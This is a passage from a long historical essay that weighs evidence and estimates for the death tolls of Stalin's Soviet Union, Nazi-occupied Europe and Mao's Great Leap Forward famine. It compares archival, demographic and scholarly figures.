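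Nakonechnyi (2020), another historian of the camps, called the book an important milestone in a Russian review. His own research also challenges the usual figures. According to *Dead souls*, the University of Oxford's summary of one of his talks, the accepted view is that 1.7 million of 18 to 20 million prisoners died, and scholars have hardly questioned the data since the archives opened. In an article for the University of Helsinki, Nakonechnyi shows that thousands of people whom one Siberian office had listed as escaped had died of hunger and exposure. He considers medical release a much larger source of error, because camp doctors deliberately kept the deaths of prisoners released this way out of their registers. He studies mortality among released prisoners in *The Gulag's "Dead Souls"* (2022).

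The number of prisoners released as invalids sets a rough limit on the correction to the death toll. The camps discharged around a million of them between 1930 and 1955, and some recovered. Even if all of them had died within weeks, the toll would rise from 1.7 million to 2.7 million, less than half of Alexopoulos's six million. Other gaps in the records could add to this, but they would have to be enormous to make up the difference. Scholars still dispute the size of the correction, and Nakonechnyi has answered Wheatcroft in *Gulag Medical Releases* (2024).

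### The famine of 1931–33

In 1930 Stalin announced that he would "liquidate" the kulaks as a class. The police shot tens of thousands of them and deported many more, and officials forced the remaining peasants to give up their land and animals to collective farms. The state could take grain from a collective farm much more easily than from a hundred separate households. It needed the grain to feed the cities and to export, since exports paid for the machinery for Stalin's industrial programme.

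The harvests of 1931 and 1932 were poor, partly because of the weather and partly because collectivization had disrupted farming. The state kept collecting grain, and the peasants starved. The nomads of Kazakhstan were the first to die in large numbers. About 1.3 million people died there, and around a million fled the republic, some 200,000 of them abroad. Hunger then spread through parts of Russia and was at its worst in Ukraine in early 1933.

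Snyder puts the total for the whole Soviet Union at more than five million, including 3.3 million in Ukraine. His Ukrainian figure lies between the two demographic reconstructions of 2.6 and 3.9 million. His total is cautious, because if the higher reconstruction is right, Ukraine and Kazakhstan alone lost 5.2 million people, not counting deaths in Russia.

### Did Stalin mean people to starve?

Conquest believed that Stalin inflicted the famine on purpose, and the archives gave him some strong evidence. In the summer of 1932 Vyacheslav Molotov, one of Stalin's closest colleagues, returned from Ukraine and warned the Politburo of "the spectre of famine". The Politburo decided to fulfil the grain collection plan whatever the consequences. In early 1933 the state still held about three million tons of grain in reserve, which Conquest considered far more than enough to prevent the deaths that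 followed. On 21 January Stalin and Molotov secretly ordered officials to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban, a region of southern Russia, to look for food.

Ellman thinks Stalin probably just did not care, and he has several replies. On 25 July 1932 Stalin still thought the harvest "undoubtedly good" for the country as a whole, and he accepted that Ukraine's collective farms needed some reduction in their quotas. The state also collected less grain in the farming year 1932–33 than in any other year of the decade, so the size of the harvest must have mattered as well as the state's demands. Nor would a wish to kill Ukrainians explain why Kazakhs and Russians starved.

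The point about grain collection is weaker than it looks, because a smaller levy on a much smaller harvest can still leave a village with nothing. Stalin's optimism in July 1932 is also weak evidence of what he knew the following January, when he was ordering the police to turn back hungry people. By then he was at least knowingly leaving them to die, which Rummel would count as democide.

The deaths of Kazakhs and Russians are a better objection, but only to the claim that the whole famine was an attack on Ukraine. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian) compares death rates across Soviet regions. Mortality in 1933 was higher where ethnic Ukrainians made up more of the population, even outside Ukraine, and differences in how much food a region could grow did not explain the pattern. This is good evidence that Soviet policy treated Ukrainians worse than other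 hungry peasants. It doesn't settle whether Stalin intended their deaths or accepted them as a consequence of his policy, so the famine stays in the broad count.

### What the archives changed

Before the Soviet archives opened, estimates of Stalin's victims differed by many millions, and nobody could check them. *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993) compares the main published estimates with the records of the police and the camp administration. The table gives the paper's comparison for Conquest's estimates, using the 1990 edition of his book on the Terror.

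| | Conquest | Archives |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests, 1937–38 | 7–8 million | about 2.5 million |
| Camp population, 1938 | about 7 million | 1.9 million |
| Camp population, 1952 | 12 million | 2.5 million |
| Deaths in camps, 1937–38 | 2 million | 160,084 |
| Executions, 1937–38 | 1 million | 681,692 |

Some Soviet writers' estimates were much further off than Conquest's. Anton Antonov-Ovseenko and Olga Shatunovskaya had each put executions at seven million. Getty and colleagues could document about 2.3 million deaths from execution and in camps, prisons and kulak exile for the whole Stalin period. They warned that this total omitted some groups, such as the peoples deported during the war, and might count other people twice.

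Conquest admitted that some of his early figures had been too high, but he did not trust the new ones. The police report gave only 4,464 executions for 1939 and 1940, too few to cover even the prisoners shot at Katyn. He also pointed out that several officials with access to secret files had reported around 20 million arrests and seven million deaths after 1935. One of his sources for such numbers was a newspaper article by Sergo Mikoyan, the son of a Politburo member. Ellman looked up the reference but could not find the article. The memoirs of Mikoyan's father, which Mikoyan later edited, put the number of people shot between 1934 and 1941 at about a million.

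Conquest's view of how many people had been through the camps was better supported. The Gulag held far fewer prisoners at any one time than he had believed, but it also released far more each year, so turnover was huge. Ellman calculates that 18.75 million prisoners entered the Gulag between 1934 and 1953, counting people again if they returned. This roughly matches the older high estimates of the number sentenced. The archives therefore suggest that the camps were less deadly than Conquest had thought, but that their reach was just as wide.

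The economist Rosefielde (1997), in *Documented Homicides and Excess Deaths*, used revised census data to dispute the low figures. He calculated that the Soviet Union had 9.7 million excess deaths between 1929 and 1938, and argued that Stalin had killed at least 5.2 million people and probably about ten million. He presented this as a refutation of Getty and colleagues, who he said had claimed that at most two million people could have died, including from famine. But their limit of two million applied to executions and deaths in custody or exile during the 1930s, and they explicitly excluded starvation.

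Rosefielde's breakdown shows that the two sides disagreed little about repression. His 5.2 million consists of 1.6 million people who were executed or died in custody or exile, 2.8 million who starved in 1933, and 0.8 million who died from other effects of collectivization. The 1.6 million is compatible with a limit of two million. His case for ten million is weaker. He reasons that since more than half of the excess deaths were killings, most of the rest probably were too. But he reaches "more than half" only by counting famine deaths as killings, and a high death rate alone doesn't show whether people were murdered or died of a disease such as typhus.

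### Six million or nine million

Snyder concludes that the Soviet government under Stalin deliberately killed about six million civilians. The total rises to about nine million when he adds foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and imprisonment in the camps. Both figures are far below the estimates of 20 million or more that were common during the Cold War.

The lower figure depends mainly on whether the famine in Ukraine counts as deliberate killing. Snyder counts the 3.3 million people who starved there in 1932 and 1933 as victims of "a deliberate killing policy". He puts deaths from the Great Terror and other shootings at no more than a million, and does not itemize the rest. The narrow count is more than four million with the famine deaths included, but about one million, nearly all of them shot, for those who agree with Ellman and Wheatcroft that the famine was not a proven murder.

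This dispute affects the higher figure much less, because that figure includes famine deaths whether or not Stalin intended them. Adding five million famine deaths to the middle count also gives roughly nine million. The two totals agree partly because both calculations use the same Soviet records. Both would rise if many more prisoners died after release than the registers indicate.

Other broad counts are higher because they cover more. Some include the famine that followed the Second World War, or wartime deaths for which Stalin and Hitler share the blame. Others start in 1917 and include the civil war and the famine of 1921–22, before Stalin was in charge. Rummel's total of 62 million covers the whole Soviet period and depends heavily on estimates of the camp population made before the archives opened. Caplan's 20 million is much closer to the modern evidence, but still about twice what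 the records of Stalin's rule support.

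## Nazi Germany and occupied Europe

Hitler's government deliberately killed more people than Stalin's, nearly all of them between the invasion of Poland in September 1939 and Germany's defeat in May 1945. Snyder estimates that the Germans deliberately killed about 11 million non-combatants. About half were Jews, and the next largest group was captured Soviet soldiers, most of whom starved. The uncertainty is mostly about numbers, because the Germans' intentions are seldom in doubt, unlike Stalin's in the famine.

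### From shooting to gas

The mass murder of Jews began after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Mobile squads called Einsatzgruppen followed the army and shot Jews over pits, with the help of police, soldiers and local people. At Babi Yar, a ravine outside Kyiv, they shot 33,771 people in two days that September (Delport 2022, reviewing Alex Kay's *Empire of Destruction*). Snyder thinks perhaps a million Jews in the occupied Soviet Union were dead by December, when Hitler seems to have made it known that he wanted all Jews killed.

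Shooting needed little equipment, but Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and his deputy Reinhard Heydrich feared that it would leave the gunmen unfit for normal life after the war, and they asked for a "less burdensome" method. The programme to kill disabled people had already used carbon monoxide. The killers now used it in gas vans and, from 1942, in the gas chambers at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. Only 102 of the roughly 1.5 million Jews who entered these three camps survived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At the peak of the Holocaust, Nazis murdered more than 14,000 Jews* (2019). At Auschwitz-Birkenau the killers used hydrogen cyanide. The shootings also continued, and in November 1943 the Germans shot 42,000 Jewish forced labourers in three days.

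The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* attributes about 2.7 million Jewish deaths to five killing centres (Auschwitz-Birkenau, Treblinka, Bełżec, Sobibór and Chełmno) and about two million to shootings in more than 1,500 places. It also counts 800,000 to a million Jews who died in ghettos, labour camps and concentration camps, and at least 250,000 who died elsewhere, such as on forced marches. Snyder's figures are 2.8 million gassed and 2.6 million shot.

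The Germans confined Jews in ghettos, closed districts with too little food. Hans Frank, who governed occupied Poland, wrote in his diary that sentencing 1.2 million Jews to die of hunger deserved only a marginal note (*Remembering Dr Mark/Meir Dvorjetski*). Deaths from such deliberate starvation belong in the narrow count.

### How historians reach six million

No single German document gives the total. One way to estimate it is to add up the deaths at each place. Railway and camp records show how many people the Germans deported to the killing centres, and the Einsatzgruppen reported their shootings to Berlin. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Compiling the Estimates on Numbers Exterminated* describes a statistical report that Himmler commissioned from an official named Korherr. Korherr reported that the Jewish population of the Reich and German-occupied central Poland had fallen by 3.1 million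 between 1933 and 1942. That figure includes emigrants, so it is not a death toll. Himmler had the phrase "special treatment" in the report replaced with wording about transport to the East.

The historian Franciszek Piper used archive documents to compare the number of people who arrived at Auschwitz with the number who died there. The Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum's *Number of deportees by ethnicity* gives his figure of about 1.3 million deportees, of whom about 1.1 million died, a million of them Jews. This death toll was far below the early post-war estimates. The correction did not lower the Holocaust total by millions, because scholars had also calculated that total without relying on camp figures.

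That other method starts with each country's Jewish population before the war and subtracts the survivors and those who escaped. In the Soviet Union, about 2.1 million Jews lived in areas that the Germans later occupied. About a million fled or joined the Soviet army, and the Germans killed almost all the rest, for a loss of 1 to 1.1 million. Yad Vashem's *Estimated Jewish Losses In The Holocaust* combines such calculations by specialists on each country. It estimates that between 5.6 and 5.86 million of about 9.8 million Jews died.

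Subtracting the post-war Jewish population from the pre-war one gives an imprecise death toll. Borders moved during the war, and refugees can appear in the figures for two countries. Some survivors registered in several towns while they searched for relatives. Christians whom the Nazis classed as Jews were missing from the pre-war counts, and some Jewish children who survived in Polish religious institutions were missing from the post-war ones. Yad Vashem thinks the remaining error is no more than a few per cent. Jacob Robinson added up wartime reports on ghettos, camps and massacres and reached 5.82 million, which is within Yad Vashem's range.

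In the 1985 edition of *The Destruction of the European Jews*, Raul Hilberg estimated that 5.1 million Jews died in the Holocaust. Yad Vashem notes that he used Jewish populations as of 1937, while the sociologist Jacob Lestchinsky used 1939 populations and estimated 5.96 million.

| Country | Yad Vashem | Hilberg |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 2.9–3.0 million | up to 3.0 million |
| Soviet Union | 1.0–1.1 million | over 0.7 million |
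| Hungary, Romania, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia | 1.02–1.07 million | 0.77 million |
| All other countries | 0.67–0.69 million | about 0.64 million |

Open-air shootings could account for most of the gap between Hilberg's total and the museum's. In his table of deaths by cause, Hilberg attributes 1.3 million deaths to them, about 700,000 fewer than the museum does. The killing centres account for almost none of the gap, because both sources put deaths there at about 2.7 million, although Hilberg's figure is higher for Belzec and lower for Treblinka. His use of 1937 borders cannot explain the gap by itself, because moving a border only moves deaths from one country to another.

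Yad Vashem has also spent seventy years collecting the names of the dead. Some come from archives and others from "Pages of Testimony", on which relatives and friends record what they know about a victim. In November 2025 it announced that it had identified five million people (The Algemeiner's *Names of 5 Million of 6 Million Jews Killed in Holocaust*). It hopes AI tools will help it recover another 250,000 names, but expects that many of the remaining victims will never be identified. Unless the list contains many duplicates, it is evidence against Hilberg's total of 5.1 million. If that total were right, Yad Vashem would have named 98 per cent of the victims, which is hard to believe because the Germans often killed everyone in a community who could have remembered the others.

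### The killing rate in 1942

Annual totals don't show how fast the murders happened. Operation Reinhard, the campaign to murder the Jews of occupied Poland, lasted 21 months and killed about 1.7 million people. In a 2019 study in *Science Advances*, the mathematician Lewi Stone examined how those deaths were spread over time.

The Nazis had destroyed nearly all the records of the killing, so Stone used data on 480 deportation trains from 393 Polish towns and ghettos. The historian Yitzhak Arad had compiled each train's date, place of departure, destination and number of victims. Most deportees died within hours of arriving, so the date of a train is a good guide to the date of death. Stone sorted the deportations by day, then added deaths at Auschwitz and in mass shootings further east.

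Stone found that the Germans and their helpers killed at least 1.32 million Jews in August, September and October 1942. This was about 14,300 people a day, and perhaps a quarter of all the Jews who died in the Holocaust. They shot about 292,000 and gassed the rest. On 19 July, Himmler had ordered that nearly all Jews in occupied Poland be killed by the end of the year. In The Conversation's *Quantifying the Holocaust*, Stone also cites an SS officer's recollection that four days later Hitler "ordered all action speeded up". The killing slowed in November because few Jews were left in the area.

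Stone disputed the common scholarly claim that the Rwandan genocide of 1994 was faster than the Holocaust. The killers in Rwanda murdered about 8,000 people a day over 100 days, little more than half the rate he found for 1942. Tammes (2022), in *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide*, replied that a larger target population makes a higher daily number possible. He calculated monthly death rates of 223 per 1,000 Jews in Stone's three months and 396 per 1,000 Tutsis in Rwanda. The real difference was larger still, because his Jewish figures included only people who eventually died, and adding survivors would lower the Jewish rate.

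Tammes's measure is better for comparing the danger to an individual Jew or Tutsi. Stone's is better for showing how many people a government can kill in a day once it has organized the transport. Stone's measure also shows how little time there was to resist or send help, but it depends on the period chosen and on Arad's figures for each train.

### Prisoners of war and the Hunger Plan

German planners intended to starve many more people than those in the ghettos. Before the invasion of the Soviet Union, Herbert Backe of the Food Ministry worked on a directive, later known as the Hunger Plan, to secure food for the German army (*Starvation Genocide and the Triumph of Raphael Lemkin*). Ukraine and western Russia would supply food to Germany, while the people of their cities, whose labour Germany did not need, would get none. Harrison writes that the planners envisaged up to 30 million deaths.

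Captured Soviet soldiers were among the first to starve. Germany took millions of them in its early advances, partly because Stalin had forbidden his generals to retreat, and held them in camps with very little food. Snyder estimates that 2.6 million starved and that the Germans shot another half a million. The museum and Kay both put the death toll at 3.3 million. By comparison, about 363,000 German soldiers died in Soviet captivity.

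The Hunger Plan is a strong reason to call these deaths murder, though Wheatcroft hesitated to do so. The Nazi government had planned for tens of millions of people to starve, so it was not simply careless when its prisoners starved, and their deaths belong in the narrow count.

The deaths at Leningrad are harder to classify, because a siege is also a way of fighting a war. German and Finnish forces cut the city off in September 1941. The History Reader's *Siege of Leningrad* reports that deaths peaked at 100,000 a month in January and February 1942, and that about half a million people had died by the end of the first winter. Snyder gives a total of one million. According to Orton's *A Note on Viktor Zemskov's Estimate of Soviet Fatalities in the Second World War* (2025), the Russian historian Viktor Zemskov put the total at 700,000. Rummel's exemption for attacks on military targets fits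 these deaths badly, because starving city-dwellers was itself an aim of German policy.

German hunger policy killed about four million Soviet citizens in all, according to another essay in The New York Review of Books. If that figure includes prisoners of war, the camps and Leningrad account for most of it. The planners fell far short of their target of 30 million deaths because Germany did not win the war. Harrison sees no reason to think that a victorious Germany would have stopped before reaching it.

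### Reprisals, disabled people and Roma

When partisans attacked German forces, the Germans often killed civilians in return. Snyder estimates that these reprisals killed about 700,000 people, most of them Belarusians and Poles. Kay's estimate is a million, but it also covers Yugoslavia, Greece and other occupied countries, and includes people the Germans killed in advance to frighten the rest. Estimates for Warsaw alone range from over 100,000 (Snyder) to about 185,000 (Kay).

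The murder of disabled people began earlier, with German children. The killers included doctors and nurses who experimented with starvation and lethal injections. Snyder gives a total of 200,000 deaths. The museum gives 250,000 to 300,000 deaths among people living in institutions, including at least 10,000 children.

Estimates of Roma deaths vary more, relative to their size, than those for any other group. Snyder estimates more than 100,000, Kay about 200,000, and the museum at least 250,000 and possibly 500,000. Auschwitz is one of the better-documented sites. About 21,000 of the 23,000 Roma and Sinti whom the Germans sent there died.

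### Adding up the deaths

The table gives the range for each group. Some of the categories overlap slightly, because the prisoners of war included about 50,000 Jewish soldiers.

| Victims | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jews | 5.1 million (Hilberg) | 6 million (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum) |
| Soviet prisoners of war | 3 million (Wheatcroft) | 3.3 million (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum) |
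| Civilians in Leningrad | 700,000 (Zemskov, in Orton) | 1 million (Snyder) |
| Victims of reprisals | 700,000 (Snyder) | 1 million (Kay, in Delport) |
| Disabled people | 200,000 (Snyder) | 300,000 (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum) |
| Roma | over 100,000 (Snyder) | 500,000 (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum) |

The lower estimates add up to 9.8 million and the higher ones to 12.1 million. Snyder's 11 million is near the middle. It almost certainly includes deaths from the siege of Leningrad, because without them the figures he itemizes come to less than ten million. His better-known figure of 14 million counts the people whom Germany and the Soviet Union deliberately killed in the lands between Berlin and Moscow.

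Snyder's German total rises by roughly a tenth, to more than 12 million, when he includes foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and imprisonment in concentration camps. Adding these deaths raises his Soviet total by half, from six million to nine million. Hitler's total is therefore almost twice Stalin's for deliberate killing, but only about a third higher when foreseeable deaths are included.

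Other totals are higher because they cover more groups. Kay's *Empire of Destruction* (2021) gives about 13 million and treats the Soviet urban population as a separate group of victims. The museum lists 1.8 million non-Jewish Poles, as well as more than 310,000 Serbs murdered by the Ustaša, who ruled Germany's ally Croatia. An earlier set of museum figures, *Documenting Numbers of Victims of the Holocaust and Nazi Persecution*, also listed about seven million Soviet civilians, 1.3 million of them Jews. Including these civilians would bring the total to more than 17 million.

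That last figure is too uncertain to use as a count of murders. According to the same document, historians cannot reliably separate Soviet and Polish civilians whom the Germans targeted on racial grounds from those who died in reprisals or during military operations. Zemskov's minimum for direct Soviet civilian losses is 4.5 million, well below seven million. Rummel's 21 million and Caplan's 25 million are about twice what Snyder's evidence supports.

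### Overlap with the war dead

Nearly all of these people are also counted in the death toll of the Second World War. The Soviet figure of 26 to 27 million war dead covers every excess death between mid-1941 and the end of 1945, including deaths from violence, hunger and disease. It includes roughly three million prisoners of war, at least a million Jews and the dead of Leningrad, about five million people in all. The prisoners are especially easy to count twice because they can appear in one list as soldiers lost in the war and in another as victims of Nazi murder. Jews killed in Poland likewise appear in both the Holocaust total and Poland's war losses.

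Most of the 11 million are therefore counted in both the democide and war-death totals, and have to be subtracted from one before the two are added. The main exceptions are the comparatively few people the Nazis killed before September 1939.

### Conquest and the scale of the killing

Most of the victims had never lived under German rule before the war. About 3.2 million of the murdered Jews had been Polish citizens and another million Soviet citizens. Snyder estimates that about 165,000 German Jews were killed, and Yad Vashem puts the number at no more than 200,000, including those who had fled to countries that Germany later occupied. The other German victims included as many as 300,000 disabled people, about 35,000 prisoners whom the Nazis labelled criminals or "asocials", and tens of thousands of political opponents. The German victims therefore numbered at most about 600,000, or about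 one in twenty of the people the regime deliberately killed.

Until 1939 Stalin's government killed far more people than Hitler's, and Germany began to kill on a similar scale only after it invaded Poland. Conquest put millions more people within the Nazis' reach, and the war gave them further reasons to kill. Kay argues that the killing was part of the German strategy for winning the war, because the regime saw each group of victims as a threat to the war effort or a drain on its food.

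Bulgaria, a German ally, shows how much protection citizenship could give. The 50,000 Jews of Bulgaria proper largely escaped deportation, but the Bulgarian government deported nearly all of the more than 11,000 Jews in the parts of Yugoslavia and Greece that it had annexed.

The low toll inside Germany does not mean its government was unwilling to kill its own citizens. Germany had only about 566,000 Jews in 1933, even by the Nazis' racial definition, and many emigrated before the regime closed the border to them in October 1941. The regime deported 137,500 directly from Germany to ghettos and camps, and at least 128,500 of them died.

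## China under Mao

Mao Zedong ruled China from the Communist victory of 1949 until he died in 1976. Unlike Hitler's government, which killed mostly foreigners in wartime, Mao's government killed people in peacetime, mostly through hunger, and almost all of them were its own citizens. The famine that followed his Great Leap Forward killed roughly 30 million people, more than any other famine in history, and accounts for at least three-quarters of any defensible death toll for his rule. His government also killed a few million people more directly, but there is much less evidence about those deaths.

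### From cooperatives to communes

In the 1950s about four-fifths of Chinese people worked on the land. At first the party brought them into cooperatives of 20 to 200 households. A family could leave, and its income depended on the land, tools and labour it contributed. Farm output grew by 4.6 per cent a year under this system, according to *The Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2017).

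Mao wanted much faster growth. In November 1957 he declared in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years, and by the end of 1958 officials had merged the cooperatives into 24,000 communes of about 5,000 households each. Membership was compulsory. The commune stored the harvest and fed everyone free in communal kitchens. The state banned private grain stores and food markets and stopped peasants from moving away, which left families dependent on the kitchens even when the kitchens ran out of food.

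The Leap also took about 41 million people, a fifth of the farm labour force, out of farming between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61 per cent of the later fall in grain output to government policy. The party blamed the weather, which was bad in several provinces, but historians still disagree about how much it mattered.

### Harvests that existed only on paper

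In June 1958 a commune in Henan province reported a record wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. Other places soon claimed more, and by September officials in Guangdong were reporting a rice yield of about 450 tonnes per hectare, when a good modern crop is around ten. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, compared the harvests that 22 provinces reported for 1958 with the real ones and found that all 22 had exaggerated. Jilin's figure was the closest, at 13 per cent too high. Sichuan reported twice its real harvest, and Shandong four times.

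Mao and his colleagues began to worry about what to do with so much grain. He proposed sowing less, and the area planted with grain shrank from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959.

The state also used the false reports to set how much food it took. Local officials had to buy 80 to 90 per cent of any surplus for the state (He and Wu 2025, *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*), so an official who had invented a surplus had to find real grain to match it. When villages could not deliver, officials accused the peasants of hiding food, ransacked homes, interrogated heads of households and withheld rations.

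The table shows grain harvests, procurement and exports in millions of tonnes, alongside official death rates. The harvest and procurement figures come from Bernstein's *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* (1984), the export figures from Kasahara and Li, and the death rates from Zhao and Reimondos's *The Demography of China's 1958-61 Famine* (2012).

| Year | Harvest | Taken by the state | Net exports | Deaths per 1,000 people |
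|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 46 | 1.9 | 10.8 |
| 1958 | 200 | 52 | 2.6 | 12.0 |
| 1959 | 170 | 64 | 4.1 | 14.6 |
| 1960 | 144 | 47 | 2.8 | 25.4 |
| 1961 | 148 | 37 | −4.4 | 14.2 |

Between 1957 and 1959 the grain harvest fell by 13 per cent, but the state took about 40 per cent more grain. Even after selling some back to villages, it kept over 28 per cent of the 1959 harvest, compared with a more usual 15 to 20 per cent.

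### Grain for export

China exported grain to pay for industrial equipment and to repay Soviet loans. After the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in the summer of 1960, China's leaders decided to repay the debt in five years instead of sixteen. China did not start to import more grain than it exported until 1961.

Using a model of deaths in rural counties, Kasahara and Li estimate that there would have been 12 per cent fewer excess deaths in 1960 if China had exported no more grain in 1959 than in 1957. The net grain exports of 1958 to 1960 could have fed at least 16.7 million people for three years, which suggests a larger effect. The two results are compatible, because the model removes only the increase in exports and does not assume that every tonne kept at home would have reached a starving person.

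The same model gives a 60 per cent reduction if the state had taken the same share of the harvest as in 1957, 46 per cent if the harvest had not fallen, and 10 per cent if the weather had been as good. These effects overlap, so they add up to more than 100 per cent, but they suggest that procurement mattered more than the weather.

### Punishing officials who told the truth

Officials had good reason to exaggerate. In 1957 Mao had invited criticism of the party and then turned on the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which branded nearly half a million people as enemies. Many were local officials, and criticizing the grain policy was one of the main reasons people were branded. Mao also forced his economic planners to confess that they had been too cautious, and the party removed the leader of Henan for the same fault.

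He and Wu tested whether the purge made the famine worse. They collected the number of "rightists" from the official histories of 1,389 counties and compared it with grain procurement and death rates. Counties with more victims were more likely to report exaggerated harvests and to take so much grain that they left villagers with less than a subsistence ration. Going from a lightly purged county (55 victims) to a heavily purged one (226) raised the expected death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per 1,000. This modest difference may understate the purge's effect, because officials in lightly purged counties could also see what had happened elsewhere and be frightened by it.

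The best chance to stop the Leap came in the summer of 1959. Mao had already admitted that China was treating its peasants as Stalin had, draining the pond to catch the fish, and the leadership was preparing to moderate the Leap. Then the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized it at a party meeting at Lushan. Mao took this as an attack, turned on Peng and revived the Leap. The historian Frank Dikötter argues that a change of course at Lushan would have kept the deaths in the millions instead of the tens of millions. Yearly estimates by Fan and colleagues support this, with under a million deaths in 1958, over four million in 1959 and over ten million in 1960. The New Republic's *The Monster* reports that the party also purged 3.6 million people during the Leap.

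In 2011, James Kung and Shuo Chen offered another explanation: ambition. Some provincial leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee, while others were only alternates and could still be promoted. Kung and Chen found that the alternates' provinces had about 3 per cent more excess procurement, and they attributed roughly a sixth of the famine deaths to this kind of zeal. In 2023 the American Political Science Review, which had published the study, warned that errors in the data and in the reporting of the models made its core findings unreliable. The original data are no longer available.

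*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) had already used a different test, comparing officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, who should have been much alike in other ways. The gap in procurement between these two groups was three times the average gap between all full members and all alternates. This supports the original idea, but Kung also co-wrote the earlier work, so the finding needs an independent check.

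### Why people starved where food was plentiful

During the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more food per person. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found this pattern across 19 provinces where about 87 per cent of the famine deaths occurred. They did not trust the harvest reports, so they estimated each province's output from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these related to real harvests in ordinary years.

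In ordinary years, food output per person had no clear relationship with deaths. After the harvests of 1958 and 1959, places with higher output per person had more deaths. The pattern disappeared after the 1960 harvest, by which time the government had begun to respond. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern across 511 counties. They measured the severity of the famine there by the number of survivors of each age in the 1990 census, which officials in 1960 could not have falsified.

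Meng and colleagues attribute this to the way the state set grain quotas. It fixed each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose each person in two villages needs 200 kg of grain a year. The state expects the first village to harvest 400 kg per person and takes 200. It expects the second to harvest 250 kg and takes 50. If both harvests then fall by a fifth, the first village grows 320 kg per person and keeps 120, while the second grows 200 and keeps 150, so the village with better farmland suffers the worse famine. They estimate that this inflexibility caused 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths.

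They also calculate that the countryside as a whole kept 2,329 calories per person per day from the 1959 harvest, almost three times what people needed to stay alive. This probably overstates the margin, because Kasahara and Li found that death rates rose sharply once a county's average fell below 1,800 calories, presumably because food was also shared unequally within each county. Their finding doesn't undermine the argument about quotas, which depends on differences between regions and not on the national average. Kasahara and Li also confirm that argument at county level, finding that during the Leap a county's quota depended on its harvest two years earlier and not on the current one.

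In *Great Leap into Famine* (2011), a long review of Dikötter's book, the economist Cormac Ó Gráda writes instead that the famine was worst in China's poorest regions and where the harvest fell most. The quota explanation fits the link with falling harvests well, but it fits the link with poverty only if the poorest regions were also good at growing grain. The official data are not good enough to settle the matter.

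### From 15 million to 45 million

The official death rates imply about 15 million excess deaths. Bernstein reached this figure by taking the rate for 1957 as normal and applying the increase in each later year to a population of 650 million. The calculation leaves out unregistered deaths, so most demographers consider it too low.

Higher estimates correct for those deaths or use other evidence. Basil Ashton and colleagues reconstructed the population from censuses and a large fertility survey, and concluded that about 30 million people had died. Peng's estimate was lower. The historian Cao Shuji used local histories (gazetteers) and reached 32.5 million. Yang Jisheng, a journalist who worked from the party's own records, concluded that 36 million people had starved. He also estimated that 40 million births had not taken place. History News Network quotes the resulting "total population loss"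 of 76 million, which includes those missing births and so is not a death toll.

| Estimate | Excess deaths | Main evidence | Unregistered deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rates (Bernstein's calculation) | about 15 million | Death registers, with 1957 as the baseline | Not corrected |
| Ashton and colleagues | about 30 million | Censuses and a fertility survey | Corrected |
| Cao | 32.5 million | Local gazetteers | Depends on the gazetteers |
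| Yang Jisheng | 36 million | Party records | Depends on the records |
| Dikötter | at least 45 million | Cao's total and party archives | Raises Cao's total |

Dikötter started from Cao's total and raised it to match reports in the archives, which often gave more deaths than the gazetteers did for the same places. Bianco (2011), in *Frank Dikötter, Mao's Great Famine*, puts the increase at about 12 million deaths, while Ó Gráda puts it at 50 per cent. Bianco's number fits Dikötter's final figure better, since adding half to Cao's 32.5 million would give almost 49 million.

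Ó Gráda's main objections are that Dikötter did not engage with the demographers, whose estimates range from 18 to 32.5 million deaths, and that he assumed a normal death rate of only 10 per 1,000 people a year. Ó Gráda thinks that the rate was probably about 25 just after the revolution and that the Communists could not have cut it to 10 in under a decade. If they had, they would have saved more than 30 million lives before the famine began.

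In a population of 650 million, each additional death per 1,000 in the baseline death rate reduces the estimate of excess deaths over four years by 2.6 million. Raising the baseline from 10 to 15 would reduce it by 13 million, about the same number that Dikötter added to Cao's total. Dikötter's archival work does show that some gazetteers understate the deaths. But he could not use archives from Anhui or Henan, two of the worst-hit provinces, and discrepancies in some places are a weak basis for correcting the national total. About 30 million remains the better-supported figure.

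### The very low estimates

Some Chinese writers put the famine's death toll far lower. The mathematician Sun Jingxian claims 2.5 million, and Yang Songlin gives a range in the title of his 2021 book, *There Were 2.6–4 Million Deaths in the Three Years of Difficulty*. Ó Gráda calls totals of two or three million ridiculously low in *Leaping into Darkness* (Dublin Review of Books, 2014).

Sichuan's death rates alone contradict the low totals. Officials there recorded 25, 47, 54 and 29 deaths per 1,000 people in the years 1958 to 1961, compared with 12 in 1957. Even using the province's smaller 1953 population, these rates imply about 6.5 million excess deaths, more than either writer's total for all of China. Anyone who accepts the low totals must therefore reject the government's own death rates and argue that officials with strong reasons to hide deaths invented millions of them.

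A 1988 survey also provides evidence that does not depend on the death registers. The government asked almost half a million women about every pregnancy they had had and whether the child survived. Zhao and Reimondos used the answers to study the worst-hit provinces and found that child deaths rose sharply during the famine. Like any survey of survivors, this one probably understates the deaths.

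### Beatings during the famine

Some people died from violence rather than starvation. Officials beat people for stealing food, hiding grain or failing to work, and cut off the rations of others. Dikötter describes militias in the Xinyang district of Henan clubbing 67,000 people to death. More than a million people starved in the same district between October 1959 and April 1960.

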